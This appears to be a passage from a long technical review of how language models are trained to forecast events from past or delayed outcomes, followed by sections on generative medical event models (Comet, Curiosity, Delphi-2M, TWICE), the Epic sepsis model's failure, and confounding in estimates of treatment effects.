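In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a program write 5,620 yes-or-no questions from news articles, each about an event days or weeks ahead. A separate language model looked up the answers in later news. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 of the questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They then tested it on the other 500, which had later dates, and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The table shows the Brier scores.

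| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The trained model improved its score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and 19% on the generated ones. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

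Much of what the model learned was probably how confident to be. Before training, it was barely better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. When Turtel and colleagues grouped its Metaculus forecasts by probability, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.2175 on average. Shifting the forecasts in each group to remove that difference would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.2175², or 0.047, to about 0.200. That is roughly 70% of the improvement from training. The estimate is generous because it fits the correction to the test questions themselves. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their trained model with a simple correction like this.

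They also have a commercial interest in the result. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, and their paper directs readers to the company's platform for generating training data. The company's blog promotes the same method for predicting supply-chain disruptions. But the researchers published the model and the training questions, so others can check the work.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an early version of OpenForecaster, another model that learned from questions a program generated from daily news. With only 8 billion parameters, it forecast about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Its developers used past events because waiting for future ones would have delayed useful feedback by weeks.

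Mantic trained GPT-OSS 120B on about 10,000 past questions. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Afifi and colleagues, training added about 7 points when the prompt included background research and only 3 when it didn't. Mantic published the result on the website of Thinking Machines. Mantic builds forecasting systems and used Thinking Machines' training service for this work, so both companies benefit from a good result.

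### Several forecasts from one outcome

In most of this work, researchers collect the background reading before training starts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search for itself and asked it about each event on several dates. At each date, the model could search only the news available by then. One election result, for example, can be used to grade forecasts made six weeks, three weeks and one day before the vote. Repeating the questions in this way turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 graded forecasts.

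They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and tested it on 230 later events. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors for every answer and can't be compared with the scores above. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771, the untrained model scored 0.731, and the trained model scored 0.626, about the same as Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624.

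A version that trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on several dates per event improved the score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome, and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. If a long wait made outcomes less useful for learning, the earliest forecasts should have benefited least. But those forecasts also had the most room to improve, and even they were made only weeks ahead.

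To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several other models the articles that its trained and untrained versions had found. The trained version's articles improved these readers' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. But when both versions read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, and it did better by 0.035 even with no articles. As with Qwen3-32B, most of the improvement came from choosing better probabilities.

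The team also tested a GLM-4.5-Air that it had trained with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles in advance. That model improved on the FutureX benchmark, but its score on the 230 events got slightly worse, from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better). It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Ye and colleagues suspect that training with supplied articles had taught it to rely on too little evidence. They were testing a rival's method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

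Afifi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, to search. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. On 265 later questions, the model scored 0.254 at about 5% of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256.

A gap of 0.002 is far too small to rank the two models. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the standard error over 265 questions is 0.012, six times the gap, and establishing a lead that small would take about 38,000 questions. Both models also scored slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

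Part of the reason is that Afifi and colleagues chose questions on which the market was uncertain and hid the market price from the models. The market scored 0.189 on the same questions. AlphaBet also trailed the crowd, giving the actual outcome about two-thirds of the crowd's probability on average (a geometric average, because the comparison uses logarithms). Training on past outcomes has helped small models catch up with larger ones, but neither experiment produced a model that beat the market.

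### Training on events that haven't happened yet

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models on real future events. Every day their system writes about 2,000 questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain date. It selects 500 that cover a balanced range of topics. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and final probabilities. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the outcomes, gives each stored attempt a reward and updates the model.

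The wait is therefore about one day, but around 36% of the questions still have no answer by the deadline, because the event was rescheduled or the website hasn't published the result. The system discards these, which leaves about 320 a day.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The gains carried over to multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But the models could visit prediction markets and betting sites, so they may partly have learned to look up other people's odds.

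The experiment shows that a model can learn from outcomes that arrive after it has answered. It provides little evidence about longer waits, which Han and colleagues call an open problem. With a 90-day wait, every update would use attempts by a version of the model from 90 days earlier. This kind of reinforcement learning works best on attempts by the current version, because the mistakes that need correcting may have changed since the older version.

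The best test of delay would train two copies of a model on the same questions, giving one the outcomes immediately and the other the outcomes after a wait. Neither FutureWorld nor the experiments on past questions include this comparison. The test shouldn't be expensive, because a developer could use an archive of settled questions and withhold each batch of outcomes for 90 rounds of training. If the delayed copy did nearly as well after receiving the same number of outcomes, the wait would only make learning start later, as in the stochastic case that Joulani and colleagues analysed.

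### How the answers leak

FutureWorld's models could not have had access to the outcomes. Every other experiment here depends on keeping the outcomes from a model that may already have been trained on text about them. In a backtest, any information about the outcome that reaches the model is called leakage, and it makes the model look more accurate than it would be on a real forecast.

The most obvious source is the model's own memory. A model trained on text about the result of the 2024 American election can't truly forecast the winner. Developers therefore rely on a model's "knowledge cutoff", the date when its maker says its training data ends, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this date is unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no information on when Joe Biden met Xi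 Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

Some researchers have instead tried telling a model to ignore information from after a set date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. Some of the questions had settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest had settled after. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of the gap in performance. It worked better for business questions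 than for politics, possibly because elections get much more coverage.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't expose the problem. Models that specialise in long reasoning almost never mentioned later events, and 98.8% of their explanations passed that check. Yet their remaining gap was larger than the other models', at 0.097 against 0.067 when both explained their reasoning.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues tested both models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, which is good evidence that DeepSeek's advantage came from memory.

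Search engines are another source of leaks. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines sometimes get the date wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before the award. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

Even when a search returns only pages with the right date, their ranking can hint at later events, because a present-day search engine ranks old pages using what has happened since. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

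Sometimes the fact that a question has been settled reveals its answer. Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have been settled by 2025 only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and 10% in another, reveal their answers in this way.

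Questions that a program writes from old news have a related problem. They can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. The dataset's creators also added altered versions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers still got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Both *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster generate questions from news, but Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk in *Future-as-Label* by writing each question only from articles published before the forecast date.

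The training experiments vary in how well they guard against leaks. AlphaBet trained and tested only on events after the public release of GLM-4.5-Air and searched a stored collection of dated articles, which is about as safe as a backtest can be. *Future-as-Label* relied on Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. By the time Alibaba released Qwen3 in spring 2025, all or nearly all of the training questions had settled, and probably some of the test questions had too. Such a leak would also have helped the untrained model, so it wouldn't easily explain the whole improvement.

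Backtests can underrate a model as well as overrate it, because strict filters can leave it with outdated information. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction markets, removed pages dated too late and had another language model check what was left. On the question about Trump and Iran, the filter rejected two pages that the forecasting model tried to open, including a Wikipedia article. The model ended up relying partly on an article from August 2024 to forecast an event in June 2026.

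### Claims that didn't hold up

In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced that a language model had beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The model was ahead only after a statistical correction to its probabilities, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, ran an informal test on different questions and did not get the same result. Critics also suspected that information about the outcomes had leaked to the model, through confusion about its knowledge cutoff and wrong dates in Google's search results.

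A later system, AIA Forecaster, narrowly beat the superforecasters' median on two past rounds of ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested it on 64 questions that were still open, but said these were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

The bots on Metaculus and ForecastBench forecast open questions, but few of the models in the training experiments have done so. FutureWorld's models have, and Foresight-32B, a Lightning Rod model trained with the *Future-as-Label* method, reached first place in a live sports ranking. Mantic has done well in live Metaculus tournaments, but it may not have used its specially trained model. The scores for AlphaBet and *Do Your Own Research* come from backtests.

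### When chance decides the reward

Luck can give a good forecast a lower reward than a bad one. The table of rewards shows that if Trump had met the Iranians, training would have favoured the forecast of 60% and pushed the model away from 10% and 20%, even if 10% had been the most sensible forecast on the evidence.

Over many questions, the luck averages out. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time and the model can say either 30% or 50%. The better forecast gains 0.16 when the event doesn't happen and loses 0.24 when it does:

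0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = +0.04

The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.18, so distinguishing the two forecasts at the usual 95% level takes about 81 outcomes. Distinguishing 30% from 35% takes about 1,290. A model that learns from outcomes needs far more examples than one that learns from an answer key, even if every outcome is known immediately.

Levy tested this directly in his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025). He trained three versions of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded the first for getting close to the right answer. For the second, he treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random result, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0. He rewarded the third only for using the right format.

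After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right, and the one that learned only the format got about 67.5%. The model trained on random results averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. At this scale, chance had removed the benefit of knowing anything about the answers. None of the models had to wait for results, so noise caused the whole loss.

Levy had the same trouble with real forecasts. When he trained models on the outcomes of past questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything. He had more success using Polymarket's current price as the correct answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, when both read the same short summaries. Using the market price removes most of the noise, and the price is available while the question is still open, so there is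 no need to wait for the outcome. But the model is rewarded for agreeing with the market, so this training can't show whether it forecasts better than the market.

### A flaw in the reward calculation

Levy's failure with past outcomes may have had another cause. The usual training method divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation. This does no harm when an answer is either right or wrong, but it can distort probabilities.

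Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model's forecasts vary between 5% and 15%. If the event doesn't happen, 5% scores 0.02 more than 15%. If it does, 15% scores 0.18 more. These differences balance because 0.9 × 0.02 equals 0.1 × 0.18, so training doesn't push the average forecast away from 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. Training then pushes the model towards 5% nine times out of ten, and equally hard towards 15% only once in ten, so the model becomes overconfident.

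Ye and colleagues trained models with and without this step. Models trained with it gave worse probabilities but chose the most likely answer about as accurately. Turtel and colleagues had left the step out. In a later note to his thesis, Levy says he regrets keeping it and that this weakens his results on outcome-based training. His models were also small, and the later successes used larger models and more questions. It therefore seems that models can learn to forecast from outcomes despite the noise, but only with the right method and a large archive.

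### How long the archive will last

An archive of past questions becomes less useful each time a company releases a model with a later training cutoff. Once a model has been trained on text about last year's events, questions about those events are no longer a fair test of its forecasting or good practice for it. Li and colleagues point out that the best models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions. Comparing several models is harder still, because the questions must be about events after every model's cutoff.

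Filtering leaves a modest supply of questions. Afifi and colleagues had 2,378 questions left and Ye and colleagues had 1,028 training events, many of them about the same politicians and markets. Programs can write far more, but the extra questions may be trivial or give away their answers. FutureWorld's 2,000 questions a day would add up to more than 700,000 a year, but they all settle almost immediately.

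Training can also leak information between questions in the archive. A model that has just been trained on the result of an election has an unfair advantage on an earlier question about the primaries. Paleka and colleagues note that putting the questions in date order doesn't fully solve this, because the model has then always been trained on what happened just before each event, so it practises only short-range forecasts.

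What the models learn may also go out of date. *Future-as-Label* trained on forecasts up to January 2025 and tested from February, and AlphaBet trained up to February 2026 and tested from March. Neither experiment shows whether the skill would last through two years of political change. If a model mainly learns how confident to be, that may stay useful longer than knowledge of particular governments or markets, but nobody has tested this on these models.

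Long-range questions still involve a wait. A fair practice question has to be about something that happened after the model's training data ends, so a model whose data ended a year ago can practise only on forecasts of up to a year. Training it on ten-year forecasts would mean waiting another nine years or starting again with a model trained only on text at least ten years old.

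## Predicting disease and death from health records

Hospitals already have the long-range archive that the forecasting experiments lacked. To train a model on five-year outcomes, a developer can take patients' records up to 2018 and look up who had a stroke by 2023. Training only on coded medical records also excludes news and encyclopaedia articles, one common source of leakage. If waiting for the answer holds AI back, its predictions about patients should fall further behind those of other methods over longer periods, but they should stay competitive if an archive makes up for the wait.

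### From a patient's history to a risk

A medical event model processes a patient's record much as a language model processes a sentence. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to code the records, applied to 2.6 million patients at a New York medical centre. Each record opens with the starting year and the patient's age, sex and race. The visits follow in order, with codes for visit type, diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Between consecutive visits, another code gives the gap in days. Gaps of 7 and 14 days are especially common, presumably because clinics book follow-up visits by the week, so the model learns how clinics schedule visits as well as how diseases progress.

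During training, the model predicts each code from the ones before it. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the later part of every record contains the answers.

To estimate a risk, a program gives the trained model one patient's history and has it write a possible future, choosing each new code at random according to the model's own probabilities. The program then repeats this many times. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, a model for intensive care, use 50 futures for each patient. Suppose a doctor wants to know a patient's risk of a heart attack within two years, and the 50 futures (invented here) turn out like this:

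- 9 contain a heart attack within two years.
- 35 reach the two-year mark without one.
- 6 use up their allowance of codes before two years have passed, with no heart attack so far.

Under the rule that Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, apply, the six unfinished futures don't count:

risk = 9 / (9 + 35) ≈ 20%

Leaving them out amounts to assuming that about one in five of them would have ended in a heart attack. That share may be too high, because part of the two years has already passed, or too low, because the sickest patients generate codes fastest and run out soonest.

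Fifty futures give only a rough estimate of risk. An estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and if the true risk is 1%, there is a 60% chance that none of the futures contains the event. Lyu and colleagues found that running more and longer futures improved their predictions more than making the model 6.8 times larger did.

### Comet and its successor

Waxler and colleagues built a family of these models called Comet. Most of the team work at Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, so the company has an interest in the results. The data came from Cosmos, a collection that Epic's customers share, and covered 115 billion events from 118 million patients between January 2012 and April 2025. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing.

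They first trained many small models to find the best size for a given amount of computation. The best number of parameters grew roughly as the 0.52 power of computation, and the best amount of training data as the 0.51 power. Ten times the computation therefore calls for slightly more than tripling both. As the models got better at predicting the next event, their clinical predictions improved too, and on most tasks the improvement had not levelled off.

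The scaling result supports the data-abundance account less directly than it appears to. The largest Comet model, with a billion parameters, processed 1.7 trillion tokens, but its training records contain only 136 billion. It went through the same patients about twelve times, so much of the extra training added no new cases.

Waxler and colleagues also trained separate models for individual tasks, on up to five million patient histories each. They conclude that Comet generally matched or beat these models across 78 tasks without task-specific training, but their tables support a more modest claim. On the 44 tasks about later outcomes that they scored by AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing), Comet's largest version was ahead on 20, level on two and behind on 22. Comet was well ahead on hospital readmission within 30 days, scoring 0.770 against the specialised model's 0.718.

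Comet won all 18 comparisons on telling similar liver, pancreas and joint diseases apart, but the specialised models in those comparisons had trained on a much wider range of patients and scored close to chance. However, Comet also did better on all six tasks about new diseases on a measure that gives more weight to whether the flagged patients fall ill. Overall, Comet roughly matched the specialised models, which is still impressive for a single model.

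*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Comet's successor, which Epic dates to August 2026. The model has 4.3 billion parameters and draws on data from 191 million patients, including children. Its AUROC for readmission is 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the older model in the same test. It predicts new diseases about as well as the older model.

Curiosity improved on Comet most in predicting laboratory results two to four months after a change of treatment. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, the average error fell from 1.07 to 0.73 percentage points. Comet did worse than the specialised models on all four laboratory tests, but Curiosity's errors are smaller than theirs. The wait for these results was the same for both models. Comet sorted each laboratory value into one of ten groups, while Curiosity uses thirty. Nagarathnam and colleagues think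 the finer groups helped, although they also changed the model's size and training.

They also say that the model isn't ready for routine clinical use. All their results come from past records, and they haven't shown that its percentages are accurate for individual patients. It still needs testing in local hospitals, in important groups of patients, and in settings and years that its data didn't cover. Hospitals may never learn of deaths that happen at home, so some patients recorded as survivors may have died. Predicting what happens to patients after a change of treatment also doesn't show what effect the change would have.

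Nagarathnam and colleagues therefore call for prospective studies, in which researchers record the predictions first and then see what happens to the patients. Researchers can train a model on archived records without waiting for outcomes, but they have to wait for them in this final check. For a five-year risk, that takes at least five years.

### Predictions for longer periods

Waxler and colleagues tested predictions of 14 outcomes, such as stroke and worsening kidney disease, over one year and three years. The table shows the average AUROC across all 14.

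| Model | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, largest version | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Best specialised model for each task | 0.831 | 0.864 |

Both scores rose over the longer period, but this doesn't show that the distant future is easier to predict, because the three-year tests include everything that happens in the first year and use a smaller group of patients. Many of the outcomes are also probably not new illnesses. Among patients with high cholesterol, 20% had a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year of a treatment change, while only 1.3% of the general population developed heart failure for the first time within two years. Many of the patients with high cholesterol who had the diagnosis must already have had heart failure, and a longer period gives doctors more chances to record it again.

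The comparison between the two rows is more useful, because both kinds of model were tested on the same patients. Comet scored slightly higher than the specialised models at one year but slightly lower at three, and its position relative to them worsened on 13 of the 14 outcomes. The specialised models also had to learn from three-year outcomes, yet their scores rose more than Comet's, which complicates any use of this result to support the strict feedback-loop account.

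The more likely cause is that Comet has to simulate three years one event at a time and discards any future that stops short of that, whereas a specialised model estimates the three-year risk directly. Nagarathnam and colleagues confirm that the older model's length limit often cut off its longer predictions. Similarly, TWICE matched the best of 144 specialised set-ups overall (0.836 against 0.834), but was better at predicting events that change care within a day and worse at predicting death.

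Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, made predictions much further ahead. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. It predicts whether a person's next event will be death or one of more than 1,000 diagnoses, and when it will happen. They found that performance improved with more data, and that a larger model helped only up to a limit set by the amount of data available. This supports the data account more directly than Comet does.

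Delphi-2M's average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. The researchers calculated these scores within groups of the same sex and similar age, so a forecaster who knew only a person's age and sex would score about 0.5 in both cases. Delphi-2M's advantage over that forecaster was still about three-quarters as large at ten years (0.20, compared with 0.26 for the next diagnosis).

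The model did less well on a harder test, in which Shmatko and colleagues gave it the records of about 63,600 people up to age 60 and simulated one future for each person. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and twenty years later fewer than 14% were. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time, so the model's lead fell from 4 or 5 percentage points to at most 2.

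Most of the decline came from the person's own medical history losing its predictive value. A serious infection at 59 is little help in predicting health at 79, however many records the model has learned from. Shmatko and colleagues found that blood poisoning raises the predicted risk of death only briefly, while the effect of cancer lasts for years. Any forecaster working from a twenty-year-old record has the same problem. The decline is therefore at least as consistent with ordinary uncertainty as with slow feedback, since the model had decades of past diagnoses to learn from, despite gaps in the records.

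The decline also varies between diseases over the same wait. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports predictions from cancer patients' blood tests over periods from 10 days to two years. The overall AUROC fell from 0.682 to 0.644. For cardiovascular disease it fell from 0.787 to 0.682, but for kidney disease it was still 0.741 at two years. If waiting for outcomes caused the losses, they would probably be more similar across diseases.

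A longer forecast period doesn't always lower the score for predicting death. For patients entering hospital, Curiosity's AUROC was 0.916 for death within 7 days and 0.942 for death within 30. For patients entering a hospice, it fell from 0.848 at 7 days to 0.821 at 30. A month is long enough for differences between ordinary hospital patients to show, but most hospice patients are already close to death, and the exact week is hard to predict.

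Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the standard risk scores doctors already use, and it predicted death better than existing scores for mortality. It predicted diabetes less well than a single HbA1c test, both for the next diagnosis and up to 24 months ahead. The model had no access to blood tests, so missing information explains this failure better than delay does. The mostly small gains also fit the uncertainty-ceiling account, though neither Delphi-2M nor Comet was tested against doctors' own estimates.

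### Common and rare conditions

If a model's accuracy depends on how many past cases it has learned from, it should do worse on rare conditions than on common ones, even when both take equally long to appear. Waxler and colleagues tested predictions of six new diagnoses over the same two years.

| New diagnosis within two years | Share of patients | Comet | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.801 | 0.822 |
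| Dementia (age 60 and over) | 0.6% | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| Asthma | 0.8% | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 1.1% | 0.839 | 0.828 |
| Heart failure | 1.3% | 0.891 | 0.894 |

Comet does best relative to the specialised models on the two most common conditions, as the data account predicts. But its worst result by far is on heart attacks, which are three times as common as new alcohol use disorder. Its highest score is on dementia, the second rarest condition.

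None of these conditions is rare in the training set, which covers 106 million patients. Even 0.3% of them is more than 300,000. Comet's difficulty with the rarest conditions may also come from estimating risk by counting simulated futures. With a risk of 0.3% and 60 futures per patient, about five patients in six would have no simulated case, and the model couldn't rank those patients against one another.

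Sickle cell disease is a better test because far fewer people have it. Only 1,933 patients in the test set qualified, which implies about 17,000 in the training set. Comet predicted their painful crises within two years with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.886 for the specialised model. For flare-ups of asthma, a far more common disease, Comet scored 0.832, compared with 0.835. Sickle cell crises tend to recur in the same people, so a patient's history predicts them unusually well.

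The same pattern appears in predictions of which joint or muscle disease a patient would be diagnosed with within 18 months. Comet scored 0.696 for osteoarthritis, one of the most common of these diseases, and 0.687 for a pair of rare inflammatory muscle diseases. Once an archive holds thousands of cases, adding more seems to matter less than how well a patient's history predicts the disease. The data account could still be right about diseases with only a few hundred patients on file, which these tests don't include.

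### General language models

Doctors could also ask a general language model to read a patient's history. *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026) describes tests of how well four models, including one called Astra, predicted diseases six months to ten years ahead. These appear to be general models rather than models trained only on health records. The researchers compared each model's basic performance with its performance when given extra context or a full scaffold.

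The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged patients who get the disease) with recall (the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags). In one set of tests, the scaffold raised the average F1 score by 6 to 10 points at every distance, including ten years. But some of that gain came from flagging more people. For Astra at five years, recall rose from 0.398 to 0.633 while precision fell from 0.653 to 0.561, which means the model flagged nearly twice as many patients. Extra context alone was a clearer improvement, since it raised recall to 0.531 with no loss of precision.

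The researchers give no measure of uncertainty for these comparisons and don't claim statistical significance. F1 scores can't be compared with the AUROC figures for Comet and Delphi-2M, so it is unclear whether a general model with a good scaffold matches a specialised one.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in this field involved a prediction that doctors could check within days. Hundreds of American hospitals used an Epic program that was supposed to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays. The program's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

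Part of the problem was that the program's predictions largely followed doctors' own suspicions. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors write when they already suspect an infection. In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, the program scored well when the researchers counted its predictions over the whole hospital stay. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to near chance when they counted only those made before the doctor's first order for a blood culture.

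Epic revised the model in 2022, changing its inputs and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures therefore describe the earlier version, but they are still a good example of a failure caused by poor data rather than slow feedback.

### What doctors already suspected

Newer models can learn from doctors' suspicions in the same way. For most of the liver and pancreas diseases that Waxler and colleagues studied, Comet had flagged more than half of the patients by the start of the visit when they were diagnosed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model detected the disease before the doctors did or responded to tests the doctors were already ordering. Similarly, TWICE sometimes treats an order for a drug as a sign of illness.

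Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from how UK Biobank collected its data, which includes hospital records for only some participants and periods. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicts rates ten times higher, on average, in people who have other hospital records. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some comes from gaps in the data. Training on more records with the same gaps wouldn't fix this.

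### New hospitals and later years

Testing a model in a new place over the same prediction period shows how much local differences matter. Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. The Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight, which may account for some of the small loss. *Saga* (2026), which describes a model for cancer patients, reports drops of about 0.03 on three measures at new medical centres. The model's AUROC for major events fell more as the prediction period grew, from 0.905 at 30 days to 0.821 at five years, but without another forecaster tested over the same periods, we can't tell how much of that drop any method would have shown.

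Comet and Curiosity were tested less strictly than Delphi-2M on how well they handle changes over time. Epic's researchers divided the patients at random, so the models learned from some people's records for the same years in which they had to predict what happened to others. The training records already reflected the effects of any new drug or guideline. Delphi-2M learned from records up to June 2020 and then had to predict diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022. Shmatko and colleagues found no substantial shift in the pattern of diagnoses, but two years is a short time for medical practice to change.

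A long wait for outcomes could harm predictions in a way that adding older records can't fix. If a drug came into use in 2024, nobody will know its five-year results before 2029, but researchers can train a model on its 30-day results within months. To measure the harm, they could train models on records up to a fixed date and compare how quickly the 30-day and five-year predictions lose accuracy afterward.

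## Treatment effects and clinical trials

A risk model estimates what will happen to a patient. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment would change, which is harder to learn from records. Write Y(1) for what happens to a patient who takes a drug, and Y(0) for what would have happened to the same patient without it. The drug's effect on that patient is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and nobody ever sees both terms. Anyone can check a five-year risk after five years, but no amount of waiting will reveal how a treated patient would have done untreated.

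### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients, and the drug prevents deaths among both the severely and the mildly ill.

| | On the drug | Deaths | Not on the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

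Overall, 25% of the patients on the drug died, compared with 16% of the others. The drug looks deadly because four-fifths of the people who took it were severely ill. If all 1,000 patients had taken it, 175 would have died, compared with 250 if nobody had.

A model's prediction of a 25% risk for patients on the drug is a good one, but subtracting the 16% risk for patients not on the drug doesn't give the drug's effect. The reason for giving the drug also affects the outcome, a problem called confounding by indication.

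An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can estimate a treatment's effect correctly by comparing equally ill patients. But doctors don't record everything they notice, so even a million records from the same hospital would still give the wrong answer, with a smaller margin of error.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who gets the drug. Each group then has about the same mix of severe and mild cases, and the death rates are about 17.5% and 25%. However, the trial gives only an average effect, and somebody has to pay for it and run it.

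### Testing TWICE with opposite drugs

Lyu and colleagues checked whether their intensive-care model, TWICE, had learned what drugs do or only which patients get them. The check was demanding because they had trained the model on ordinary records from one Massachusetts hospital group rather than on data from trials.

To estimate a drug's effect, a program takes a patient's record up to a decision, such as what to do about a high potassium reading, and simulates two sets of futures. It writes an order for the drug into the record in one set, and blocks the drug and its alternatives in the other. The estimated effect is the difference in how often an outcome appears in the two sets. The researchers decided in advance which outcomes to examine and in which direction each should change.

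TWICE predicted side effects well. Insulin raised the predicted chance of dangerously low blood sugar within six hours by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs tested in the same patients raised it by at most 0.6 points. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that shouldn't affect blood pressure or potassium within hours, barely changed the forecasts.

TWICE failed on the values that doctors were trying to correct. Insulin lowers potassium and potassium chloride raises it, yet TWICE predicted that both would help patients whose potassium was too high. It predicted that insulin would raise the chance of the next reading being below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 points, and that potassium chloride would raise it by 1.3. Lyu and colleagues compared a right treatment with its opposite in four situations, and the opposite treatment did not make the predicted value worse in any of them. In the predictions for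 patients on a ventilator with too little oxygen in their blood, turning the oxygen down appeared to help about as much as turning it up.

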